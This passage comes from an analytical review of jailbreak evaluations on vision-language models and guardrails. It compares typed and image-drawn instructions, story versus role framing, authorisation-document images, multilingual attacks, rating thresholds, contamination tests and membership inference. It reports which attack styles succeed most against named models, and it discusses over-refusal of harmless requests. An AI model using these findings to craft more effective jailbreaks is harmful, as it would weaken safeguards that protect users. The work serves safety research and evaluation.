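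Other researchers have found that images matter much less. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models with directly harmful typed requests and concluded that the harmful text is the main influence on whether a model refuses. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of the time whether they received a harmful image, a blank one or none. The two findings are compatible, because a moderate change in the refusal threshold has little visible effect on requests so plainly harmful that a model almost always refuses them. The change is easier to see on borderline requests, and many jailbreak prompts are written to be borderline.

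A matched comparison should include a version with the typed request and a blank image. Comparing that version with text alone shows the effect of adding an image, regardless of its content. The evaluator should also test harmless requests in the same versions, to distinguish better judgement from general caution.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further with a factorised test, which combines every option for each ingredient of a prompt with every option for the others. It combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request, five types of relevant picture and two carriers for the instruction, which is either typed beside the picture or drawn as text in the image. The team sent the resulting 16,320 prompts to 16 models, producing 261,120 answers. An attack succeeds if the judge scores the answer at least 4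 out of 5, meaning that it gives actionable help.

Typed and drawn instructions both came with a picture, so the presence of an image can't explain the difference between them. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and drawn ones 40.6%. Models might have done less harm with drawn instructions only because they couldn't read them, so Wang and colleagues also counted misunderstandings, which affected 4.1% of answers to drawn instructions and 0.4% of answers to typed ones. Without these answers, the success rates were 50.9% for typed instructions and 42.3% for drawn ones, an only slightly smaller gap.

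Individual models again differ widely from the average. Changing the carrier moved the success rate by 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and 34.6 points for Kimi K2.5, but by less than one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A result about typed and drawn instructions on one model is therefore poor evidence about another.

In a separate comparison of pictures, the success rate was 34.8% with no image, 37.0% with a blank one and 47.7% with a picture of an authorisation document, such as a permit for the requested activity. The blank image's small average effect doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the effects would largely cancel out if some models became stricter and others more permissive. Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat pictures of authorisation documents as a sign that the request is legitimate. In the full test, these pictures were the most effective of the five types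 for eight of the 16 models, but the least effective for Gemini 3 Flash.

The framing of a request had the largest effect on whether it succeeded. Averaged over the 16 models, requests framed as stories succeeded about 64% of the time, compared with 23% for requests that told the model to play the role of a system. This 41-point difference is about four times the difference between typed and drawn instructions. An evaluator who rewords a request while turning it into an image could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the image.

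GPT-5 judged all the answers in the main results, including its own, and had the lowest success rate of any model (2.2%; the highest was 78.4%, for GLM-4.6V). Human experts agreed closely with its scores, and the overall success rates from the two sets of scores differed by only 0.3 percentage points. But that is a pooled figure, so it doesn't rule out leniency towards GPT-5's own answers. Any such leniency would matter more for ranking models than for comparing typed with drawn instructions on the same model, where it would probably affect both results.

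### The same prompts in seven languages

In an earlier and smaller study, presenting the instructions as images instead of typed text usually made attacks more successful. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, sent harmful requests to three models as typed text and as images of black letters on a white background, in English and six other European languages. They took three samples of 140 prompts from a public collection and machine-translated them. They tested both versions with and without a standard jailbreak instruction. The language model GPT-4o judged the answers.

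Without the jailbreak instruction, the attack success rates in three of the languages were:

| Model | English, typed | English, drawn | German, typed | German, drawn | Slovenian, typed | Slovenian, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% | 5% | 2% | 19% | 2% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 29% |

The drawn version had the higher rate in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and language. On Llama 4 Scout, the two versions tied in German, and the drawn version had the lower rate in English. An evaluator who tested only in English would have found small effects that differed in direction and missed the large ones in Slovenian.

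The typed version had no image, so part of each difference could come from the presence of one. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the image raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate by 19 points in Slovenian but only 4 in English. Derner and Batistič attribute the larger effects in Slovenian, Czech and Valencian to weaker safety training in languages with less data. They acknowledge that translation errors may have affected the results, and that they checked only some of the translations and the judge's labels by hand.

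The result probably differs from MMJailBench's largely because the typed requests had different success rates. GPT-4.1 mini gave a harmful answer to only 1% or 2% of the plain typed requests, so its rate could hardly fall when the requests moved into an image. MMJailBench's framed requests already worked half the time as typed text, so their success rate could rise or fall. Whether putting an instruction in an image helps an attacker therefore seems to depend on the model, the language and how well the typed version works.

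### Different tests for text and images

Some safety reports give separate scores for text and images without matching the prompts. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tested seven models in January 2026. Five of them answer questions in text and can read images. For these, the team reported the share of safe answers to ordinary harmful prompts and to jailbreak attacks:

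| Model | Ordinary prompts, text | Ordinary prompts, with images | Attacks, text | Attacks, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 92.1% | 54.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 82.5% | 41.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 83.3% | 33.4% | 78.9% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 72.0% | 31.4% | 58.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 68.0% | 46.4% | 68.3% |

In the table, GPT-5.2 resists image attacks better than text attacks by 43 points, but this doesn't show that images make it harder to attack, because the two tests used different requests and different attacks. For text, Ma and colleagues applied 30 attack methods to 100 harmful requests, and some of the methods adapted to the model's replies over several turns. For images, they used 8,138 ready-made prompts from three public collections. They left out image attacks that improve by repeatedly querying the target, because making the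 images would have been slow and unreliable. The text attacks were probably stronger, particularly since the adaptive ones were among the most effective.

The scores for ordinary prompts aren't matched either. The team removed easy items from three of the five text collections but filtered none of the image collections. One of the text collections also tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions, which has no counterpart among the image collections.

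According to the report's abstract, all models became substantially less safe under both text and image attacks. The text scores support this, but the image scores don't, because GPT-5.2 gave safe answers more often to the image attacks than to the ordinary image prompts, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same on both. Ready-made attacks may have been easier to refuse than subtler prompts, such as memes with an implied harmful meaning.

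The other two models in the report generate images. Under attack, Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 54.0% of the time and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 19.7% of the time. These rates can be compared with each other, but not with the scores of models that answer in text.

Comparing models within one column of the table is more reliable, because each model received prompts from the same collections and the same automated judge determined the share of safe answers. The team could have measured the effect of images by sending the 100 text requests again as images with the wording unchanged.

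### The same prompts on newer models

After the first round, Appen sent its 726 prompts to four newer models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Twelve raters scored the 2,904 new answers and added 34,848 ratings, for a total of 82,256 over the two rounds. The published attack success rates were:

| First round | With images | Text only | Second round | With images | Text only |
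|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

Appen concluded that attack success rates had risen by 8 percentage points for the GPT models and 10 for the Claude models, and had fallen by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. It also found that the difference between text and images had almost disappeared for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Omni.

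Not all of these pairs are simple upgrades. As the names suggest, Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus. A difference within either pair may reflect size or design more than progress in safety.

### How Appen counted a successful attack

Ford and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response from any model, but their published rates match the share of individual ratings above "not at all harmful". The stated definition could not produce a separate rate for each model. For GPT-4o's text-only prompts, 1,783 of 5,926 ratings (30.1%) were above "not at all harmful", and the published rate is 0.30. The other seven combinations of model and modality also match.

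The distinction matters because the same ratings can give very different results. In a hypothetical test, ten raters score the answers to 100 prompts, and three of the ten see some harm in each answer. The share of ratings above the lowest level is 30%. The success rate is 0% if a prompt counts as successful when most raters see harm, but 100% if one rater is enough.

Appen's measure also gives a "mildly harmful" rating, defined as a minor and negligible impact, the same weight as an "extremely harmful" one. The appendix to the second round lists how many ratings each model received at each level, so a reader can recalculate the results with a stricter threshold:

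| Change between rounds | Any harm (Appen's measure) | Moderately harmful or worse | Very harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B to Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 37.6% → 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 20.5% → 18.2% |

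The conclusion about GPT reverses. GPT-5 received more ratings of "mildly harmful" than GPT-4o (13.9% compared with 4.0%) and slightly more of "moderately harmful" (7.2% compared with 5.8%). It received about as many of "very harmful" (4.0% compared with 4.2%) and far fewer of "extremely harmful" (1.4% compared with 5.2%). Whether GPT-5 was less safe on these prompts depends on whether a reader cares more about frequent minor problems or rare serious ones. Raters also found GPT-5 harder to judge, choosing the same level 62% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-4o. Across all the models, they disagreed most often between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful, the same boundary that Appen's measure uses.

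Claude's rate rises at all three thresholds, though the increase shrinks from about 8 points to about 1. (Appen's figure of 10 points starts from a rate of 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but its rating counts give 10.7%.) Pixtral and Qwen improve at all three thresholds.

The threshold helps explain why studies of the same model can disagree widely. Wang and colleagues found success rates of 2.2% for GPT-5 and 9.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Appen reported 27% and 19%. MMJailBench counts only scores of 4 or 5 as successes. Applying the same rule to Appen's ratings gives 5.5% and 4.4%, which brings the figures much closer, but the two studies still rank the models in opposite orders.

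### Two figures for GPT-4o

Appen's account of the second round gives two incompatible attack success rates for the older GPT-4o on text-only prompts, 0.043 in the main text and 0.30 in the appendix. Ford and colleagues also reported 0.30. GPT-5's text-only rate is 0.262, which is about 4 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's if the appendix is right, but about 22 points higher if the main text is right.

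The evidence strongly favours 0.30. It matches the rating counts from the first round, and Appen reports a 4-point fall for text-only prompts, which requires a starting point of about 0.30. The main text also describes GPT-4o as more vulnerable to text than to images, but its figure for images (0.067) is higher than its figure for text (0.043).

Some of the wrong figures probably came from a different table. Ford and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the chance of a successful attack after adjusting for differences between prompts and raters. For text and image prompts combined, their estimates were 0.067 for GPT-4o, 0.028 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.715 for Pixtral 12B. In the account of the second round, 0.067 and 0.72 appear as success rates for image prompts, and Claude's rate is "below 0.03". It is less clear where 0.043 came from, because the adjusted estimate for GPT-4o's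 text-only prompts was 0.191.

Even the 4-point fall is weak evidence of an improvement. With 363 text-only prompts per model, a simple calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Comparing answers prompt by prompt might narrow this margin, but the summary figures don't allow that. The 18-point rise for GPT prompts with images is well above the margin, though it too depends on counting mild harm as success.

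Appen also wrongly states that text-only prompts were more effective against every model in the first round. They were less effective against Qwen VL Plus, according to Appen's own figures in both rounds of publication.

### What happened to refusals

The raters also marked default refusals, which are answers that decline to engage with the prompt at all. According to Appen's appendix, default refusals made up 62.8% of ratings for GPT-4o in the first round, 31.1% for Qwen VL Plus and 12.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the second round, they made up 40.0% for Qwen Omni, 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for GPT-5. These figures contradict Appen's claim that the Claude models had the highest rates of default refusal in both rounds, which Appen uses to explain their low harm scores.

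Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest share of harmful ratings in the second round, at every threshold. Since it hardly ever gave a default refusal, most of its harmless answers must have engaged with the prompt, perhaps by explaining why it would not help or by offering a safe alternative. Appen is right to recommend counting refusals separately from harm, as its own data illustrate.

Refusals also help explain the change in GPT's results with images. By Appen's estimates, GPT-4o gave a default refusal to about 83% of the prompts with images and 40% of those without, which would account for much of the low success rate of image attacks against it. GPT-5 gave almost no default refusals to either kind, and attacks with and without images succeeded at nearly equal rates. GPT-4o's resistance to image attacks may therefore have been general caution about requests with pictures. Appen sent no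 harmless requests, so nobody can tell from its data whether GPT-4o would have refused those too.

### Reused prompts, new raters and silent updates

Sending the same prompts in both rounds makes the results comparable, but it also gives developers a chance to train on those prompts. The companies that ran the first-round models received all 726 prompts in 2025 and may have logged them. Appen has also published sample prompts and answers on GitHub. The improvements for Pixtral and Qwen could therefore come from either greater robustness or training on the prompts. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as tests for whether a model was trained on particular prompts.

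A decline in safety is harder to explain by prior training on the test prompts, because developers normally train models on jailbreak prompts to teach them to refuse. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seen Appen's prompts in safety training, the attack success rate should have fallen, but it rose. Other possible causes of the rise include the change of raters and the move away from default refusals.

The red teamers' method also favours newer models. When a model refused in the first round, they could revise the prompt and try again, so some of the final prompts were adapted to the first four models. A prompt that exploits a quirk of one model tends to work less well on another, even one that is no safer overall. Success rates might therefore have fallen in the second round without any improvement in safety, which is another reason to discount the gains for Pixtral and Qwen.

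The raters also changed between rounds. The 12 people in the second round produced exactly 12 ratings for each of the 2,904 new answers, so they didn't rate any of the old answers. If they were stricter than the first 17, the new models would look worse than they were. Strictness alone probably doesn't explain the results, since "mildly harmful" ratings more than doubled for GPT and Claude but fell slightly for Qwen. Appen could have measured any difference in strictness by mixing a few hundred answers from the first round into the second without telling the raters.

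Developers can also change a system without announcing it. A product name such as "GPT-4o" may refer to different versions at different times, and a company can alter the filters around a model without changing the model. Derner and Batistič limited this risk by running all their tests on one day, 14 June 2025, and by using a dated version of GPT-4.1 mini. A dated version normally fixes the model but not the provider's filters.

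The best protection is to test the old and new releases on the same day with the same judges. If the old release scores differently than it did in the first round, something other than the new model has changed. Evaluators can keep a copy of an open-weight model such as Pixtral 12B, but they can't rerun a closed model after its developer withdraws it.

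## Known jailbreak prompts against new ones

When a model refuses an old set of jailbreak prompts, it may be robust, or its developer may have trained it on that set. An evaluator can try to tell which by also sending new prompts. The result is hard to interpret, because "trained on jailbreak prompts" can mean several things and because new prompts usually differ from old ones in ways besides age.

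### Three meanings of "trained on jailbreak prompts"

A developer may have trained a model on the exact prompts in the test. It may have used other prompts from the same family, such as different stories built on one template. Or it may have used many kinds of attack, hoping that the model would learn to recognise a harmful aim however an attacker presents it. The expected refusal rates differ:

| Training data | Old prompts | Reworded old prompts | New prompts, same family | New kinds of attack |
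|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact test prompts | High | Lower, if the model learned only the wording | Little gain | Little gain |
| The same family of attacks | High | High | High | Little gain |
| Varied attacks | High | High | High | Some gain |

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests in general even if its training set included the test prompts, so refusal rates are better evidence of what a model learned than of what its training data contained. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) base their definition of contamination in *ConStat* on this distinction. They call a model contaminated if it does better on a test, relative to other models, than its score on a similar test would predict. By this definition, a model that trained on the test items but does equally well on new ones is not contaminated.

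The variety of the training data seems to matter. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a public set of safety-training data that contains plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and harmless ones. A model trained only on the plain harmful requests became very good at refusing them but improved only slightly against attacks. Training on the full set improved the result on HarmBench, a separate test, by 85.1% relative to the original training mix.

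### OpenAI's robustness claim for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI openly trains on attacks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra credits new training techniques with making the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company cites its own tests and a programme of "jailbreak testing and remediation", and says it retests the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

OpenAI trains its models on jailbreak prompts of some kind and fixes jailbreaks that testers find, though "remediation" could mean retraining the model, changing a filter or both. It doesn't publish the training prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether they include public collections. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of training data, which doesn't show whether a particular prompt was included.

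Some of the training attacks come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while they learned to resist it. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company used it to generate prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that try to override a model's legitimate ones, and trained GPT-5.6 on them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But it refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biological jailbreak prompts in the Astra system card, which came from attackers such as GPT-Red. Training on one family of attacks would produce this gap, although the comparison is rough because the attackers had instructions to beat earlier GPT models.

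For the card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI took half from a held-out attacker, meaning one that it had not used to generate training data. It does not give separate results for that half, but a reader can work out limits. If Astra failed on 2.7% of all the prompts, and every failure was in the held-out half, it failed on 5.4% of that half. The same arithmetic gives the highest rate that Sol could have achieved there:

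| Category | Sol, all prompts | Astra, all prompts | Sol, held-out attacker | Astra, held-out attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | at most 11.6% | at least 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | at most 20.6% | at least 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | at most 43.2% | at least 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | at most 96.6% | at least 96.6% |
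| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | at most 100% | at least 83.0% |

In three of the five categories, Astra must have refused far more of the held-out attacker's prompts than Sol did. Memorising the training prompts can't explain the difference, but training on prompts from the same family still could, because OpenAI doesn't say how much the held-out attacker's methods resemble the other attackers' methods.

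The table also overstates the improvement. The attackers tuned their prompts to beat older models, so a new model would probably refuse more of them even without robustness training. A second test in the card largely avoids this problem. Its attackers adjust to the model's replies over several turns, and OpenAI describes them as "quite different from the attackers used for training". Astra improved on that test too, which is better evidence of a general defence.

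OpenAI's retests also show that results on the two kinds of prompt can differ. With its safeguards on, Astra showed no material regression on the old jailbreaks, but searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got it to help develop software exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations. The searchers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, so an ordinary attacker would have found the task harder. Once OpenAI has fixed the new jailbreaks, they too are known, and a later model's success against them will again be ambiguous.

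### Young's test of ten guardrail models

An outsider has run the comparison on a larger scale, though only with text. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which are filters that classify a prompt as safe or unsafe before it reaches the main model. Young sent each one 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

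Young suggests that training-data contamination may have inflated scores on the public prompts. But about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores higher on the public set even if none of the prompts were in its training data.

Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which allows an estimate for attacks alone. The estimates below are ranges because it is unknown how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each model classified correctly.

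| Guardrail model | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Attacks only, public | Attacks only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

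LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent loss of 26 points almost disappears, and it caught about a fifth of the attacks in each set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small loss could also be zero, but it caught only about half of the public attacks, so the small loss doesn't mean it protects well. Qwen3Guard still lost more than 50 points, which the mixture of prompts can't explain.

### Why a drop does not prove contamination

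Young's new attacks also differed in style from the public ones, many of which were openly harmful requests. Most of the new ones presented the request as research or ordinary business. The models' combined misclassification rate was between 8.9% and 27.8% in each category of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, but 96.8% on the new prompts with a business framing. Because of this difference in style, a filter trained on neither set could show the same pattern.

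Some of the new prompts are also debatable. In one published example, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. A guardrail that passes this request may be applying a narrower policy than Young's. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but the guardrails' developers might not agree with them.

The models also did poorly on some public prompts, misclassifying 56.9% of a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. If they had widely memorised public prompts, they should have done better on ones that had circulated for so long. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, and that differences in the prompts or overfitting to a style could explain the gap.

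Other comparisons have the same weakness. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper interprets this gap as memorisation. However, the first set contained prompt injections and jailbreaks, while the second contained harmful and harmless requests. A detector built to spot the wording of an attack could fail on plain harmful requests without having memorised anything.

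OpenAI had similar doubts about ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability that uses known software flaws. Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, because of "contamination concerns". Astra's success rate on that version was 31.5%. Contamination may explain part of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the two scores may not measure the same thing.

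Comparing one model's loss with another's is more informative. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B had a public score close to Qwen3Guard's (84.8%) and lost 37.9 points on Young's new prompts, while Qwen3Guard lost 57.2, about 19 more. Those 19 points are better evidence of a problem specific to Qwen3Guard than the 57, because both models faced the same change in difficulty. But IBM may also have trained Granite-Guardian on the public prompts, in which case the comparison would understate the problem.

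### Matched prompts and a control model

A better test controls for difficulty in two ways. It uses new prompts that closely match the old ones, and it includes a control model that cannot have trained on the old ones:

1. The evaluator takes a sample of public prompts and records the harmful aim, attack family, length and language of each.
2. Writers produce a new version of each prompt with the same features but different wording and a different scenario. If the prompt includes a picture, they replace that too, since a model might recognise it.
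3. The evaluator sends both sets to the tested model and to a control model whose developer finished training it before anyone published the old prompts.
4. A judge scores all the answers without knowing which set or model they came from.

The evaluator then calculates:

excess gap = (old − new refusal rate in the tested model) − (old − new refusal rate in the control)

If the new prompts are simply harder, both models should refuse fewer of them, and the subtraction removes that shared drop, leaving the tested model's extra advantage on the old prompts. For models that rarely refuse outright, the share of safe answers can replace the refusal rate.

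The control should be an open-weight model that the evaluator runs without filters, because the provider of a hosted model may have updated its filters after the prompts came out. It is also safer to choose a control that the old prompts were not written to attack. People tend to publish jailbreak prompts that work, often against models old enough to serve as controls. For example, if a control refused 60% of the old prompts and 70% of the new versions because its weaknesses shaped the old ones, a tested model that refused 90% of both would have an excess gap of 10 points without any contamination. Using several controls is better than relying on one.

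Splitting prompts at random could sometimes replace the matching. AILuminate, a general safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official one (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). If the organisers split them at random, the two sets would be about equally difficult. A collection of jailbreak prompts could be split the same way.

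### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator uses 300 old and 300 new prompts and gets these made-up refusal rates:

| | Old prompts | New prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 94% | 80% | 14 points |
| Control model | 78% | 70% | 8 points |

The excess gap is 14 − 8 = 6 points. To find the standard error, the evaluator calculates p × (1 − p) ÷ 300 for each of the four rates, adds the results and takes the square root, which gives about 4.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 15. The result is inconclusive because it is compatible with both no contamination and substantial contamination.

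The evaluator would need about 1,300 prompts per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 6 points. Fewer might be enough if the evaluator compares each old prompt with its matched version, but the evaluator would need more if prompts share a template.

The result also depends on the choice of scale. The tested model's failure rate more than tripled, from 6% to 20%, while the control's rose by about a third, from 22% to 30%. Comparing these ratios would show a statistically significant difference in the same data. Neither scale is clearly right, because nobody knows how a given increase in difficulty should affect a model that refuses 94% of the old prompts compared with one that refuses 78%. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results and, where possible, use a control with a similar refusal rate on the old prompts.

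Dekoninck and colleagues addressed this problem by using 20 reference models instead of one control. They plotted each reference model's score on the original test against its score on a similar new one and fitted a curve. The curve predicts a model's score on the original test from its score on the new one, and the estimated contamination is how far the actual score exceeds that prediction. In their illustration, a model that scored 60% on the new test should have scored 37% on the original but scored 72%, an excess of 35 points. The method needs only black-box access, but they developed it for tests of knowledge and reasoning, not refusals.

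A clear excess gap on either method would show that the model does unusually well on the old prompts, but not whether the developer trained on those exact prompts or on close copies. Inferring that for a particular prompt requires other methods. A gap of zero would not rule out training on the test prompts, because that training may have taught the model a defence that works equally well on the new versions. An evaluator who also wants to detect training on one family of attacks needs another set of new prompts from different families, with the same control.

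### Checking the method against known answers

Before relying on the excess gap, evaluators should measure how often it detects known contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues tested their own method this way, deliberately contaminating 70 models and keeping 61 for analysis. Some had trained on real test items and the rest on reworded versions. Only half of each test was used for training, so the difference in scores between the halves measured the true inflation. Their method detected 89% of the models whose advantage should disappear when the wording changed, and 98% of those whose advantage should disappear on new items of the same kind. The best rival methods detected 85% and 71%.

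To run the same experiment on refusals, an evaluator could train three copies of one open-weight model: one on half of a public jailbreak collection, one on varied attacks from elsewhere and one on harmless text. Only the first should show an excess gap. If the copy trained on varied attacks also shows one, the method is raising false alarms.

Checking existing models with published safety data takes fewer resources. WildGuard-7B, one of the guardrails in Young's study, scored 87.1% on the public prompts and 41.5% on the new ones. Its training data, WildGuardMix, is public, so anyone can search it for the public prompts. If they aren't there, a drop of more than 45 points can occur without contamination from that dataset. Another candidate is the general-purpose language model documented in *Olmo 3* (2025), which has published training data and safety scores on both harmful and harmless prompts.

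A search for test prompts in the training data has to look for reworded versions as well as exact copies. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) notes that OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as overlap for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such rules can miss a prompt whose wording has changed slightly. A more thorough method is to find the training examples closest in meaning to each test prompt and have a person compare them.

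Published data can also reveal which superficial features a model may have learned. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) inserted common refusal phrases from WildGuardMix into harmful answers to measure how often guardrail models then classified the answers as harmless, with neutral phrases as controls. Evaluators could test for similar shortcuts in jailbreak prompts by moving a phrase that is common in the training data from an old prompt to a new one.

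### Harmless lookalikes

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on both old and new attacks, so each set also needs harmless requests, as in the blank-image tests. Here, those requests should match the attacks in style and vocabulary but have an innocent aim. *Olmo 3* reports results on WildJailbreak's test prompts in which one comparison model scored 99.6 on the harmful prompts, which alone would make it look like the safest model in the table, but 5.7 on the harmless ones.

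Harmless requests written in jailbreak templates can also help to identify what a model has learned. If the model refuses these requests in an old template but answers the same requests in a new one, it is probably reacting to the old template. That would suggest that it was trained on the old family of attacks, or that a filter recognises them.

Filters can block more new jailbreak prompts without getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 than for those on earlier models, so they block more harmless requests but are less likely to miss harmful ones. A wider margin would probably catch more reworded attacks too. OpenAI similarly warns that some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, may reflect "a broader tendency to refuse requests".

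The separation measure that Zhang and colleagues used for blank images can distinguish better judgement from greater caution. SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The separation is about 2.6 for Astra and 2.7 for Sol, so on this test Astra was more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. In OpenAI's own biology test of the models without safeguards, however, the separation increased from about 3.9 for Sol to 4.9 for Astra, because safe answers to severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8% while unnecessary refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

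## Inferring from a model's answers whether it was trained on a prompt

The excess gap measures how a model handles a whole collection of jailbreak prompts. In membership inference, an evaluator guesses from the model's behaviour whether a single item was in its training data. Researchers have mostly used this method to look for private or copyrighted material, but in principle an evaluator could use it to look for test prompts.

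### A score, a threshold and two error rates

Most methods rely on the same expectation, which is that a model will be more confident or more accurate on items it trained on. They work in three steps:

1. The evaluator sends the item to the model and turns the response into a number, the score.
2. The evaluator picks a threshold. Items on one side of it count as members (in the training data) and items on the other side as non-members.
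3. The evaluator tries the method on items whose status is already known. The true positive rate is the share of members that the method labels as members. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members.

A method that flags 60 of 100 known members and 20 of 100 known non-members has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%. A stricter threshold might lower these to 25% and 5%. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

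A method with a respectable AUC can still make mostly wrong accusations. If a developer had trained on 10 of 1,000 public jailbreak prompts, the method above would flag 6 of those 10 and 198 of the other 990, so 97% of its flags would be wrong. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 5%, is therefore more useful than the AUC for supporting an accusation.

### Scoring an image with MaxRényi-K%

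Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced a score called MaxRényi-K% for models that read images. Such a model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The score measures how evenly the model spreads those probabilities. To test an image, the evaluator does the following:

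1. Send the image with an instruction such as "Describe this image in detail" and save the description.
2. Send the image, the instruction and the description back to the model, and read the probabilities at each position.
3. Calculate the Rényi entropy H at each position, where α is a setting that controls how much the likeliest tokens count:

   H = 1 ÷ (1 − α) × log(sum of every probability raised to the power α)

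4. Average the K% of positions with the highest entropy. If the average is below the threshold, the image counts as a member.

Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability. With α set to 2, made-up probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.20, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.08. If a four-token description had entropies of 0.20, 0.05, 1.08 and 0.35, its score with K at 100 would be the average of all four, 0.42. With K at 0, which the team defines as the highest single value, the score would be 1.08.

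Li and colleagues tested the score on three open models. The members were older Flickr photographs that all three models had trained on, and the non-members were photographs uploaded from January 2024, after the models came out. The best AUC was 0.743 for LLaVA 1.5, 0.795 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.697 for LLaMA Adapter v2. In a second test, the image generator DALL-E 2 made each non-member from a member's caption, so the two groups showed similar subjects. The best AUC fell to 0.563 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.625 for LLaMA Adapter v2. Differences between old and new photographs may explain some of the success in the first test.

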